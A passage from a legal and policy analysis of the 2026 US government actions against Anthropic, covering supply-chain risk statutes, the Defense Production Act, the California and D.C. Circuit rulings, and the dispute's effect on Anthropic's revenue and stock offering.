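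1. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer jointly recommend action, after finding a significant supply-chain risk.
2. The agency notifies the company and, as far as security allows, tells it what the recommendation is based on. The company has 30 days to respond.
3. The agency head considers the response, consults the chief information security officer, and makes a written finding that the action is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The finding must specify which procurement or class of procurements it covers.
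4. The agency notifies Congress.

An agency head who finds an urgent national security interest can reverse much of this sequence, excluding the company first, hearing its objections later and completing the other steps "as soon as practicable". Anthropic received its notice the day after Hegseth signed the determination, so it had no chance to respond beforehand, which is allowed only under the urgent procedure.

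An agency acting under Section 4713 can exclude a company from its own procurements or direct its contractors to exclude the company from subcontracts. It can also find that the company is not a "responsible" supplier, which disqualifies it from an award. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the court's description of the determination as covering purchases of AI goods or services from Anthropic. The Section 3252 letter was much narrower, covering only national security systems. A Section 4713 decision by the Pentagon does not bind the Treasury. The 2018 act provides for separate exclusion orders through a council of agencies, but the government had not issued one against Anthropic by April 2026, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*,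 a law firm's account of the litigation.

A company has 60 days to challenge a Section 4713 action, and only the D.C. Circuit can hear the challenge. The judges can overturn a decision that is arbitrary, unconstitutional, outside the statute, procedurally improper or without substantial support in the record. They may also see classified evidence that the company cannot. Their ruling can be appealed only to the Supreme Court.

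Because of this rule, Anthropic had to bring two cases. It could challenge the Section 3252 designation in California, where it is based, but it had to challenge the Section 4713 designation in Washington. The two courts were applying different definitions to largely the same facts, so winning one case did not guarantee winning the other.

### One contractor, three uses of Claude

The limits of the two statutes are easier to see with an imaginary defense contractor. The company has built Claude into a system that helps commanders choose targets. Its engineers also use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for the Pentagon. Its separate civilian business uses Claude to answer customers' questions.

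Both statutes apply to the targeting system because it is a national security system that includes Claude, and Anthropic is a subcontractor or supplier for it. The Pentagon can direct the contractor to remove Claude and use another model.

In the California case, the judge asked the Justice Department's lawyer about a contractor that used Claude Code under a general license to write software for a national security system. The lawyer agreed that the Section 3252 designation would not prohibit this. The answer fits the Pentagon's regulation, which excludes equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally to a contract. Here Anthropic sells the contractor a general tool, as another company might sell it a word processor. Wiley Connect adds that the Pentagon could still tell contractors not to use Claude this way, but would need other authority, such as a term in the contract.

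That concession did not cover Section 4713. MeriTalk reported in April that the designation then in force blocked contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts, which would seem to include writing software. The appeals court's ruling, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), was about "the continued integration of Claude into the Department's information systems", whether by the Pentagon or a contractor. A tool that stays on an engineer's own computer is not obviously integrated into the Pentagon's systems, even if the software it helped write is. Coverage under Section 4713 might depend on whether the engineer gives Claude controlled government information, since processing that information counts as a covered article. A cautious contractor would probably stop using the tool, particularly because the Pentagon had ordered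 its staff to put the ban on Anthropic into all current and future defense contracts.

Neither statute applies to the customer-service chatbot, because both powers operate only through government procurements and the chatbot is unrelated to one. The Justice Department told the court that contractors could use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, whether for private customers or other federal agencies.

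Hegseth's post of February 27, with its ban on "any commercial activity", would have prohibited all three uses.

| The contractor's use of Claude | Section 3252 | Section 4713 | Hegseth's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a targeting system | Covered | Covered | Banned |
| Writing Pentagon software under a general license | Not covered, according to the Justice Department | Unclear | Banned |
| Answering customers in a civilian business | Not covered | Not covered | Banned |

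The Justice Department conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's post banning all commercial activity. It argued that the court should not take the post literally, because Hegseth had no authority to issue such a broad order. But he had not withdrawn the post by late August, and the government refused to agree to an injunction against it.

A contractor could therefore have known that the ban was unlawful and still obeyed it. The Pentagon decides who gets the next contract, and it could quietly pass over companies that kept working with Anthropic. Those companies would struggle to prove why they had lost. Its freedom to choose suppliers, seemingly the mildest of these powers, made an order with no legal basis a credible threat.

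### The Defense Production Act

Unlike the powers described so far, which keep a company out of government work, the Defense Production Act can require a company to take it. Congress passed the act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, so that the military could get steel, machinery and other supplies ahead of civilian customers.

The Act's main tool is the priority order, which requires a company to accept a contract and fulfill it before its other orders. The President, or an official acting for him, must judge the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Act defines national defense broadly enough to include energy, critical infrastructure and emergency preparedness. Priority orders can cover services as well as goods. A related power lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities by deciding how much of a scarce supply goes to each use.

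Priority orders under the Defense Production Act are routine in defense contracting. The Pentagon attaches a rating to an order, and the supplier must accept the rated order unless the regulations allow a refusal, for example because the supplier does not sell the item or perform the service, or because the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. Someone who willfully disobeys can face a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The Act protects companies from liability to other customers whose orders are delayed by a rated order. A company that objects can ask the government for an exception and then go to court.

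The government had used the Act on frontier developers before, but only to obtain information. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Act to require companies to report on the training and testing of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Hegseth's threat to make Anthropic provide Claude without its two restrictions went much further. Whether the Act would allow this depends partly on exactly what he would have ordered.

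An order requiring Anthropic to supply the existing Claude Gov to the Pentagon ahead of other customers would have been close to the Act's normal use, since Anthropic already sold the model and had the capacity to provide it. But it would have achieved little, because the Pentagon was already using Claude and Anthropic was offering to keep supplying it.

Lawyers begin to disagree about an order to supply the same model without the usage restrictions. Those who read the Act broadly would stress that it lets the President compel companies to accept contracts, and a contract has to have terms. If a supplier could attach any condition, it could defeat a priority order by choosing one the government couldn't accept. The restrictions were also purely contractual, so Anthropic could have complied without changing the model.

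Lawyers who read the power narrowly would answer that it lets the government decide who gets served first, but not change what a company sells. Anthropic had never supplied Claude to the military without these two limits, so they could count as its regular terms of sale. The company could also argue that a power designed for wartime shortages is a poor fit for a policy dispute, especially when the government says it has plenty of other suppliers. The broad reading seems better supported by the Act's wording, and the narrow one by the regulations and the Act's purpose.

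An order under the Defense Production Act to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain requests would be the hardest to defend, because engineers would have to make something new, and the regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply. The best-known precedent in the government's favor is from March 2020, when President Trump directed his health secretary to use the Act to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, which the company did not normally make. But General Motors was already preparing to produce them, so nobody had to settle whether the government could force an unwilling company to develop a new product.

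Anthropic could also object to a retraining order on First Amendment grounds, arguing that its decisions about how Claude should respond are a form of expression that the government cannot dictate. The government could reply that it was buying a tool for its own use and was not making Anthropic express anything to the public. The order would also be hard to enforce, because retraining depends on the skill and judgment of the company's staff, and the government would have trouble telling whether they had done their best. An order to train a more capable model from scratch would face the same difficulties on a larger scale.

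The Pentagon never issued an order, so no court has ruled on these questions. That uncertainty can help a government in a negotiation. A company that doubts the government's reading of the Act must still consider that a judge might accept it, and that it could face penalties if it defied an order and lost. It might also prefer to give up a contract term voluntarily and keep some influence over the details, rather than have officials write an order for it. A threat made in a meeting is harder to challenge than a formal order, because courts usually review only final agency decisions.

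Officials have a reason not to carry out the threat, because using the power and losing would weaken every later threat to use it. A company that suspects they will hold back may refuse to comply. Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms despite the threat, and he turned to the supply-chain statutes instead.

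## What have the courts allowed and forbidden?

Two federal courts have ruled on the government's treatment of Anthropic and reached opposite results. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the Section 3252 designation and the orders in the February 27 posts. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation. Neither court thought the Pentagon had to keep buying from a company whose terms it rejected. They disagreed about what further action it could take, and about whether it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term or because Anthropic criticized the government.

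### Speech, pressure and contracts

To win a First Amendment retaliation claim under the test Lin applied, a company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing even if the company had not spoken. This last step often matters most, because officials tend to have several motives.

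The government also may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on its behalf. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban books, but a distributor stopped selling the titles, and the Supreme Court held that this informal censorship was unconstitutional. The Court applied the same rule in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its gun advocacy, and had offered to be lenient about their other violations if they did. All nine justices agreed that the allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Officials may harshly criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they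 may not use threats to make them do so.

Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic resembles these cases, except that he used the Pentagon's power as a customer, not a regulator's power to punish. Lin cited *Vullo* only for the narrower point that the government cannot escape the First Amendment by describing its target as a business practice instead of speech. She struck down the ban on other grounds.

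The government has more latitude when it acts as an employer or a customer. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), an Illinois school board had fired a teacher for a letter to a newspaper that criticized the board's handling of money. The Supreme Court ruled for the teacher after weighing his interest in speaking against the board's interest in running its schools. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), it extended this balancing test to contractors. Keen Umbehr, who hauled trash for a Kansas county, said the county had ended his contract because he kept criticizing its commissioners. The Court held that the First Amendment protected him, but it let the county argue that its needs as a customer outweighed his right to speak.

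### The California case

Lin's first ruling, on March 26, was a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case. It restored the situation before the posts and left the Pentagon free to do anything it could lawfully have done on February 27. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and complied for five months. When it later asked for a seven-day delay of the final injunction, Lin refused, partly because the government had already had so long to identify any harm.

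Lin decided the case in August without a trial, since both sides had asked her to rule on the written record. The government argued that the retaliation claim involved only a negotiation, not speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei had explained the company's limits to Hegseth and then to the public, and the proper limits on the government's use of AI are a matter of public concern even when they also appear in a contract. The government did not dispute that its response would discourage others from speaking, so the remaining question was its motive.

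Lin based her answer mainly on the government's own words. Trump and Hegseth had both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. She took the phrase to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been polite and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Michael complained in his memo that the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the department. Trump and Hegseth had also announced the punishment on social media before anyone had made the formal findings, which she thought made little sense except as a way to make a public example of Anthropic.

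The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without public comment. It said it had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and had acted only when Anthropic rejected the new term. Lin answered that the restrictions had been in place for two years without causing any security concern, and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Hegseth's January memo weakens Lin's first point, because it changed the Pentagon's policy and so made a restriction that was acceptable in 2025 an obstacle in 2026.

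The government also asked for the more lenient *Pickering* test. Lin held that the test covers the government's contractual power, such as ending a contract or declining to award one, but that here the government had used its sovereign power to control people with whom it has no contract. Trump had shut Anthropic out of every agency permanently, and Hegseth had ordered private companies to stop dealing with it even in work unrelated to the military. The Justice Department's lawyer conceded at the hearing that *Pickering* does not apply to actions beyond keeping or ending contracts. Lin added that Anthropic would win even under *Pickering*, because such broad measures went far beyond what could reduce a hypothetical risk of sabotage.

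This distinction protects most ordinary procurement decisions. Lin called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and Anthropic would have had a much harder case if the Pentagon had only ended the company's contracts. But Lin wrote that earlier decisions had already ruled out ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether the Pentagon could do so.

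Anthropic also won on due process, the Fifth Amendment rule that the government must usually give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a legal right. A company has no general right to a government contract, but it has a right to be considered for one. Courts protect that right when the government takes it away while damaging the company's reputation. Lin relied on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The court held that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai, a technology company, before putting it on a public list of "Chinese military companies".

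Lin thought a warning would have made a difference for Anthropic. The Pentagon's main fear was that the company might disable Claude during an operation, and Anthropic could easily have shown that it had no way to do so. She also saw no emergency, because even if a future model might contain a hidden flaw, the Pentagon decided when to install it.

The remaining claims against the Pentagon arose under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that exceed the agency's powers or lack a reasoned basis. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity was easy to decide because the government admitted that no statute authorized it. The Section 3252 designation failed partly because Lin read the statute as covering covert sabotage but not openly stated contract terms. It also failed on procedure because Hegseth had declared that no milder measure would work, but nothing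 in the record discussed one, and his letters to Congress left out the discussion the statute requires.

Lin concluded that the Pentagon's stated reasons were probably a pretext. Michael wrote the only risk analysis one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. On March 17, Michael swore it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risks of model updates.

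Judges disagree about how hard to look for pretext when officials invoke national security. Lin relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected a contrived explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. A year earlier, in *Trump v. Hawaii*, the Court had upheld a ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries despite Trump's hostile remarks about Muslims. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* presents the Anthropic litigation as a reason to reconcile the two decisions. It argues that judges owe deference to officials' expertise, and that a four-page memo written after officials had made their decision therefore has a weak claim to deference.

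### What the government won in California

Anthropic also sued the agencies under a law that forbids them from issuing orders or imposing sanctions without legal authority. The agencies replied that they were only doing "internal IT housekeeping". Lin ruled against the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and GSA. She ruled in favor of five others, including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, because the record did not show that they had made final decisions. Four other bodies, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Social Security Administration, won on every claim because Anthropic had no evidence that they had taken part.

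The government's more important victory concerned the President's powers. Anthropic argued that neither the Constitution nor any statute allowed Trump to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that the company had not shown this. She still barred the agencies from carrying out the order, because it was retaliatory and Anthropic had received no hearing. A future president who gave a similar order in neutral language, with a plausible reason, could defend it by citing the part of her judgment on presidential powers.

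Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's ban. She also granted a permanent injunction, because setting aside the Pentagon's decisions would not have stopped other agencies from following Trump's order again. The injunction does not apply to Trump, who was not a party to the case. Agencies may still lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit case

The D.C. Circuit was less willing to intervene from the start. On April 8 Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while they considered it. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that they found the case "novel and difficult", particularly the questions of what counts as a supply-chain risk and when a security interest is urgent enough to shorten the procedure. They left both questions for later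 and weighed the harms, which MeriTalk reported as one company's financial losses against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. They did agree to hear the case quickly.

Fifteen groups filed friend-of-the-court briefs for Anthropic, and one person filed one for the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, had backed Anthropic's request for a stay in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The Industry Trade Associations (2026) represented technology companies that might face a designation themselves. In the California case, trade associations had told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any "findings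 or process".

Thayer, the government's only supporter, later criticized Lin's ruling but agreed with her that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review.

At the hearing on May 19, Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, asked whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile asked the Pentagon to reconsider, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket shows that the company had received an answer by June 4. The Pentagon evidently did not change its mind, because Anthropic filed a second petition, which the court combined with the first.

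#### The majority

Katsas wrote the September ruling, and Rao joined it. His opinion begins with how Claude works. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, such as refusing to help make biological or nuclear weapons, and also teaches it a broader set of principles called a constitution. More than once, these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what a government user asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had reason to doubt that Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

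He then considered whether this kind of doubt falls within Section 4713. He rejected Anthropic's argument that the statute requires hostile intent, and he read "manipulate" neutrally, so that it covers a developer's ordinary control over its model. CCIA quotes his conclusion that the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". He also held that judges owe the Pentagon "more deference" when it assesses threats to national security.

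On this reading, the statute could apply to any frontier developer, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. The definition would therefore do little to limit whom an agency can exclude. The limits would have to come from the statute's separate requirement that an exclusion be necessary for national security, and from judges, who have said they will defer on that point.

The due process claim failed because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic that it was excluded and why, then given the company a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

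On the First Amendment, the majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but it found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints this part of the opinion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and during 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon had responded by buying more from it. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January 2026, and acted only after the company had finally refused the "all lawful uses" term.

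Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, writing that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an executive action is lawful. He thought the substance of the post was about the contract, because Hegseth had demanded access to Claude for every lawful purpose and complained of a "veto power" over operations.

#### The dissent

Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone, so she did not need to decide why the Pentagon had acted, and she did not address the First Amendment claim.

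She used the same rules of interpretation as the majority but reached the opposite answer. According to CCIA, she also looked at the law's legislative history and concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". On that reading, openly stated contract terms such as Anthropic's are not a supply-chain risk.

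Henderson also argued that the majority's definition would turn a law about sabotage into a way to punish suppliers for hard bargaining. The statute is about the risk that someone may manipulate a product. If enforcing a restriction counts as manipulation, then a contractor that is able and willing to enforce its terms poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of it as soon as the Pentagon decides that the terms are too strict.

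The statute's wording partly supports both readings. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list of harmful acts, the introduction of unwanted functions. If every item already required malice, the word would add nothing, which supports Katsas's reading. But judges usually read a general phrase at the end of a list, such as "otherwise manipulate", in light of the examples before it, which supports Henderson's. Henderson's reading seems closer to the law's purpose, though "any person" is a strangely broad phrase for a statute meant only for enemies and criminals.

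### Where the two courts really disagree

| Issue | Lin | D.C. Circuit majority | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an openly stated restriction make a supplier a risk? | No, under Section 3252 | Yes, under Section 4713 | Mainly the wording of the statutes |
| Could the Pentagon act before hearing from Anthropic? | No | Yes | Partly the statutes, partly a different view of what the Constitution requires |
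| Was Anthropic's speech the reason? | Yes | No | Mainly a real disagreement |
| Could Hegseth ban all commercial activity with Anthropic? | No | Not decided | Only Lin ruled on the ban |

The government can obey both rulings. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own information systems and out of its contractors' work on them. Civilian agencies may not enforce Trump's order, and the Pentagon may not enforce Hegseth's ban.

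The disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile, because both courts examined the same official's decisions from the same week. Each also relied on the timing. Katsas noted that the Pentagon acted once Anthropic had refused the contract term, while Lin noted that it acted the day after Amodei criticized the government in public. Both were describing Amodei's February 26 statement, in which he rejected the term and told the public why.

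Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier supports Katsas's view. He had already threatened the designation by then, and Anthropic could avoid it by agreeing to a term, without having to stop speaking publicly. Michael's memo supports Lin's view because it lists the company's behavior in the press among the reasons the risk had grown.

The courts also applied different tests to this mixed evidence. Once Judge Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the government's action, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. The D.C. Circuit instead required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

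The courts were also judging measures of very different breadth. Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms could explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did the same, or why Hegseth tried to stop defense contractors from using Claude in their civilian work. Only the California case included those wider measures. Most plausibly, the Pentagon would have dropped Anthropic over the contract anyway, and the wider measures were punishment.

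Lin has the better argument on notice. The Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei the day after the designation, so it seems the department could have waited the 30 days that Section 4713 normally gives a company to respond. Section 4713, unlike Section 3252, expressly lets officials skip that step in an emergency, but a statute cannot override the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit's own decision in *Hesai* also supports Lin's position.

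The D.C. Circuit's ruling will probably have more influence, at least while it stands. Lin's judgment binds the parties, but other judges do not have to follow it. No other appeals court can hear a challenge under Section 4713, so for now the majority's definition applies to every agency and supplier.

### The appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. If a majority of the active judges agree, the whole court can replace the panel's decision with its own. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, focuses on the meaning of the statute and argues that the panel took key definitions from a dictionary, while Congress's statements show it had other threats in mind. This is essentially Henderson's argument. Frazier accepts that legislative history cannot settle a case by itself, but he points out that Supreme Court justices with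 quite different approaches have recently been willing to look beyond the text.

Full courts rarely agree to rehear a case. However, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, found three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive branch. He thinks it will probably rehear the Anthropic case. Three cases are little basis for a forecast, but a divided panel and a new reading of an important statute make rehearing more likely than usual. The request was apparently still pending when he wrote on November 20.

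The panel also delayed the effective date of its ruling, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The delay does little for Anthropic because the designation has been in force since March and no court has suspended it.

In the California case, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision, and the appeal was still on hold when Lin issued her final judgment. That judgment replaced the March injunction, so the government would need to file a new appeal to overturn the judgment. The government normally has 60 days to do so, and there is no clear public report that it has filed.

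### What a government lawyer could safely advise

As of December 2026, the Pentagon can use the ordinary tools of procurement with little legal risk. It can insist on an "any lawful use" term, buy from developers that accept it, and end its contracts with those that do not. Officials can also publicly criticize a company, however rudely, although a judge may later treat their insults as evidence of motive.

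For now, the government may also lawfully exclude a company under Section 4713 because it insists on its own restrictions. The full court may still change that, so a careful lawyer would recommend following the normal procedure, with 30 days' notice, to avoid relying on a disputed claim of urgency. The lawyer would also recommend explaining in writing why milder measures would not work.

Several of the steps the government took in February and March are now clearly legally risky. Officials should not tell contractors to cut all ties with a company. Agencies cannot resume enforcing Trump's order against Anthropic while the injunction stands. Section 3252 is a poor choice against an American company that has been open about its terms, at least until a higher court rules otherwise. Under *Umbehr*, an agency may not end a contract simply because the contractor criticized the government.

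The law is unsettled on at least four points:

- **Mixed motives.** The two courts disagree about how much a wish to punish speech matters when the government also has a legitimate reason to act. In practice the answer may depend on what officials write down. If they had taken the same steps against Anthropic quietly, and had kept a file that mentioned only contract terms and technical risks, Lin would have had far less evidence of retaliation.
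- **A neutral presidential order.** Lin did not decide that a president lacks the power to make every agency drop a supplier. She decided only that Anthropic had not proved it.
- **Private pressure on other companies.** *Vullo* forbids officials to threaten a cloud provider, for example, in order to punish a developer's speech. It is less clear what happens when they want to change something the developer does, such as the terms it offers or its decision to pause training. The company would have to show that they were really aiming at its speech, or find another law that they had broken.
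- **The Defense Production Act.** Neither court decided whether Hegseth could have carried out his threat to use it.

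## What did the pressure cost Anthropic, and did it change the company's position?

The Pentagon agreement was worth well under 1 percent of Anthropic's 2026 revenue, and the company's quarterly sales more than tripled during the year. Anthropic's executives were more worried that civilian agencies, defense contractors and ordinary businesses would stop buying Claude too. The March 26 injunction blocked the broadest measures after four weeks, so nobody knows how large those losses would have become. Anthropic kept its two restrictions throughout.

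### The lost agreement

The July 2025 agreement had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year if the Pentagon had spent all of it. This was a meaningful sum for Anthropic at the time. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), which draws on the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, puts its revenue at $1.2 billion for the first half of 2025 and $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports another $17 billion for July through September.

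| Period | Anthropic's revenue | What $100 million a year would represent |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | About 4% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | 0.5% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | 0.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 0.15% |

These percentages are probably too high, because the Pentagon had initially committed only about $2 million. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic took in $2 million every 16 minutes and the full $200 million in a little over a day.

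The company expected to lose more than this one agreement. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* carries a Reuters summary of the sworn statements that three executives filed with the March lawsuit. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, predicted an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of continuing contracts and subscriptions). His figure included Pentagon contracts that Anthropic expected to win but did not yet have.

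### Agencies, contractors and private customers

Civilian agencies were paying Anthropic only $1 each under the GSA deal, so their bans mostly cost the company future sales. Ramasamy said that Anthropic's recurring revenue from the public sector had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and that the company projected multiple billions of dollars in public-sector business within five years.

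When Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, contracts with government agencies made up less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026), which is based on a prospectus seen by Reuters. That figure presumably excludes Claude sold through Palantir and other contractors.

Defense contractors were a bigger concern. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said Anthropic could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from contractors and other customers that depend on the Pentagon. The loss would depend largely on whether those customers took Hegseth's post literally or followed the narrower Section 3252 letter.

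In a statement after the designation, Anthropic told customers that the restriction applied only where they used Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, nobody disputed that before the injunction, defense contractors had begun to reassess their reliance on Anthropic and many were looking to end it. The Industry Trade Associations told the D.C. Circuit in April that their members had spent weeks trying to work out what social media posts and shifting official statements required of them.

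Anthropic also lost civilian work. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched from Claude to a rival model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, said the switch eliminated more than $100 million in expected revenue.

Private customers with no legal reason to leave also became nervous. More than one hundred businesses contacted Anthropic, expressing what Smith called "deep fear, confusion and doubt" about associating with it. He said the government's actions had disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions. One customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology firm halved a $10 million one, citing the "situation" with the Pentagon. Anthropic reported all this in court only ten days after the February 27 posts. The sums were small for Anthropic, but they are the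 best evidence that the pressure spread beyond government business.

Rao estimated that the government's actions could reduce Anthropic's total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". He said he had adjusted the estimate for how likely each customer was to take the "maximal reading" of the ban.

The billions were Anthropic's forecast of what would happen if the courts did not intervene. The company had a strong reason to emphasize the worst outcomes because it was seeking an injunction, which requires a company to show harm that money could not easily repair later. But its executives made their statements under oath, and some contracts had already been switched or paused.

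The projection is at least plausible because Anthropic's sales are so concentrated. In the first nine months of 2026, its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. If one of them had dropped Claude to keep its military business, Anthropic could have lost over eight times the Pentagon agreement's ceiling. Nearly half of its revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also military suppliers.

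### Investors and the stock offering

Rao also warned that the dispute would undermine investors' confidence and raise the cost of funding the company. Some investors contacted Anthropic with concerns in March, but by June its valuation was $965 billion. Rolfes (2026) tested that figure against the company's business in PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI*. The American Bazaar quoted him in June as saying better relations with the administration could help investor confidence in the short term.

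Anthropic's accounts also suggest that investors stayed interested. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge for the increased value of its convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares.

Anthropic still described the dispute to investors as a continuing danger. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said it could suffer "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. The company also said customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy, or demand extra contractual protections. Revenue figures would not show the cost of those protections, because they would still include a customer who had won the right to leave if the government acted again.

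Anthropic also told investors in its IPO prospectus that its position on AI safety could provoke "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the prospectus lists business disruption among the potential harms.

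Such warnings are weak evidence of actual damage, because companies list many things that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits. SpaceX, for example, told investors that it could lose business if its relations with US agencies worsened. Its concern was losing government contracts, whereas Anthropic, which had few, warned that the government's attitude could damage its relationships with commercial customers and partners.

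By then investors had to consider other parts of the government besides the Pentagon. The export controls of June 2026 gave officials a way to restrict the models themselves, and *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) described the government's power to shut the company down as a problem for the offering.

According to Nolan, media reports in the weeks before the October filing put Anthropic's target valuation for the offering, expected in late November, between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. That was far above the June figure, even though the D.C. Circuit had upheld the Section 4713 designation in September. The target was only what the company hoped for, so it doesn't show how much the dispute had lowered Anthropic's value.

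### Why rising sales do not settle the question

In the California case, the government argued that Anthropic's growth in spring 2026 showed it had suffered no real stigma. The district court gave this little weight, because the growth came after the injunction. Trump's order and Hegseth's ban were in force for only 27 days, and contractors had barely begun to act on them.

The Section 4713 designation stayed in force but covered only Pentagon work, so the sales figures show the effect of only part of the pressure. Anthropic grew very quickly under those conditions, but it might have grown much less if every defense contractor had also had to choose between using Claude and working for the military.

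Fast growth can also hide a large loss of revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion. Even if the dispute had kept it from earning another $3 billion, the year would still have looked spectacular. The slowdown in growth from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third is normal for a company of this size, and Anthropic gave other reasons for its weaker results in its filing. It put the effect of price cuts and discounts at about $600 million, and blamed its return to operating losses mainly on expensive short-term compute.

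That shortage of compute may even have reduced the harm from the cancellations. A developer that has to rent extra capacity at high prices probably has more demand than it can comfortably serve, so when one customer leaves, it can sell the capacity to another.

The D.C. Circuit judged the harm in April, before most of these figures existed. According to MeriTalk, the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm without a stay, but said its interests "seem primarily financial in nature". They added that the company had not shown that the designation was deterring it from speaking. Anthropic had kept criticizing the government, which helped its public position but weakened its request for a stay.

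### Did Anthropic give way?

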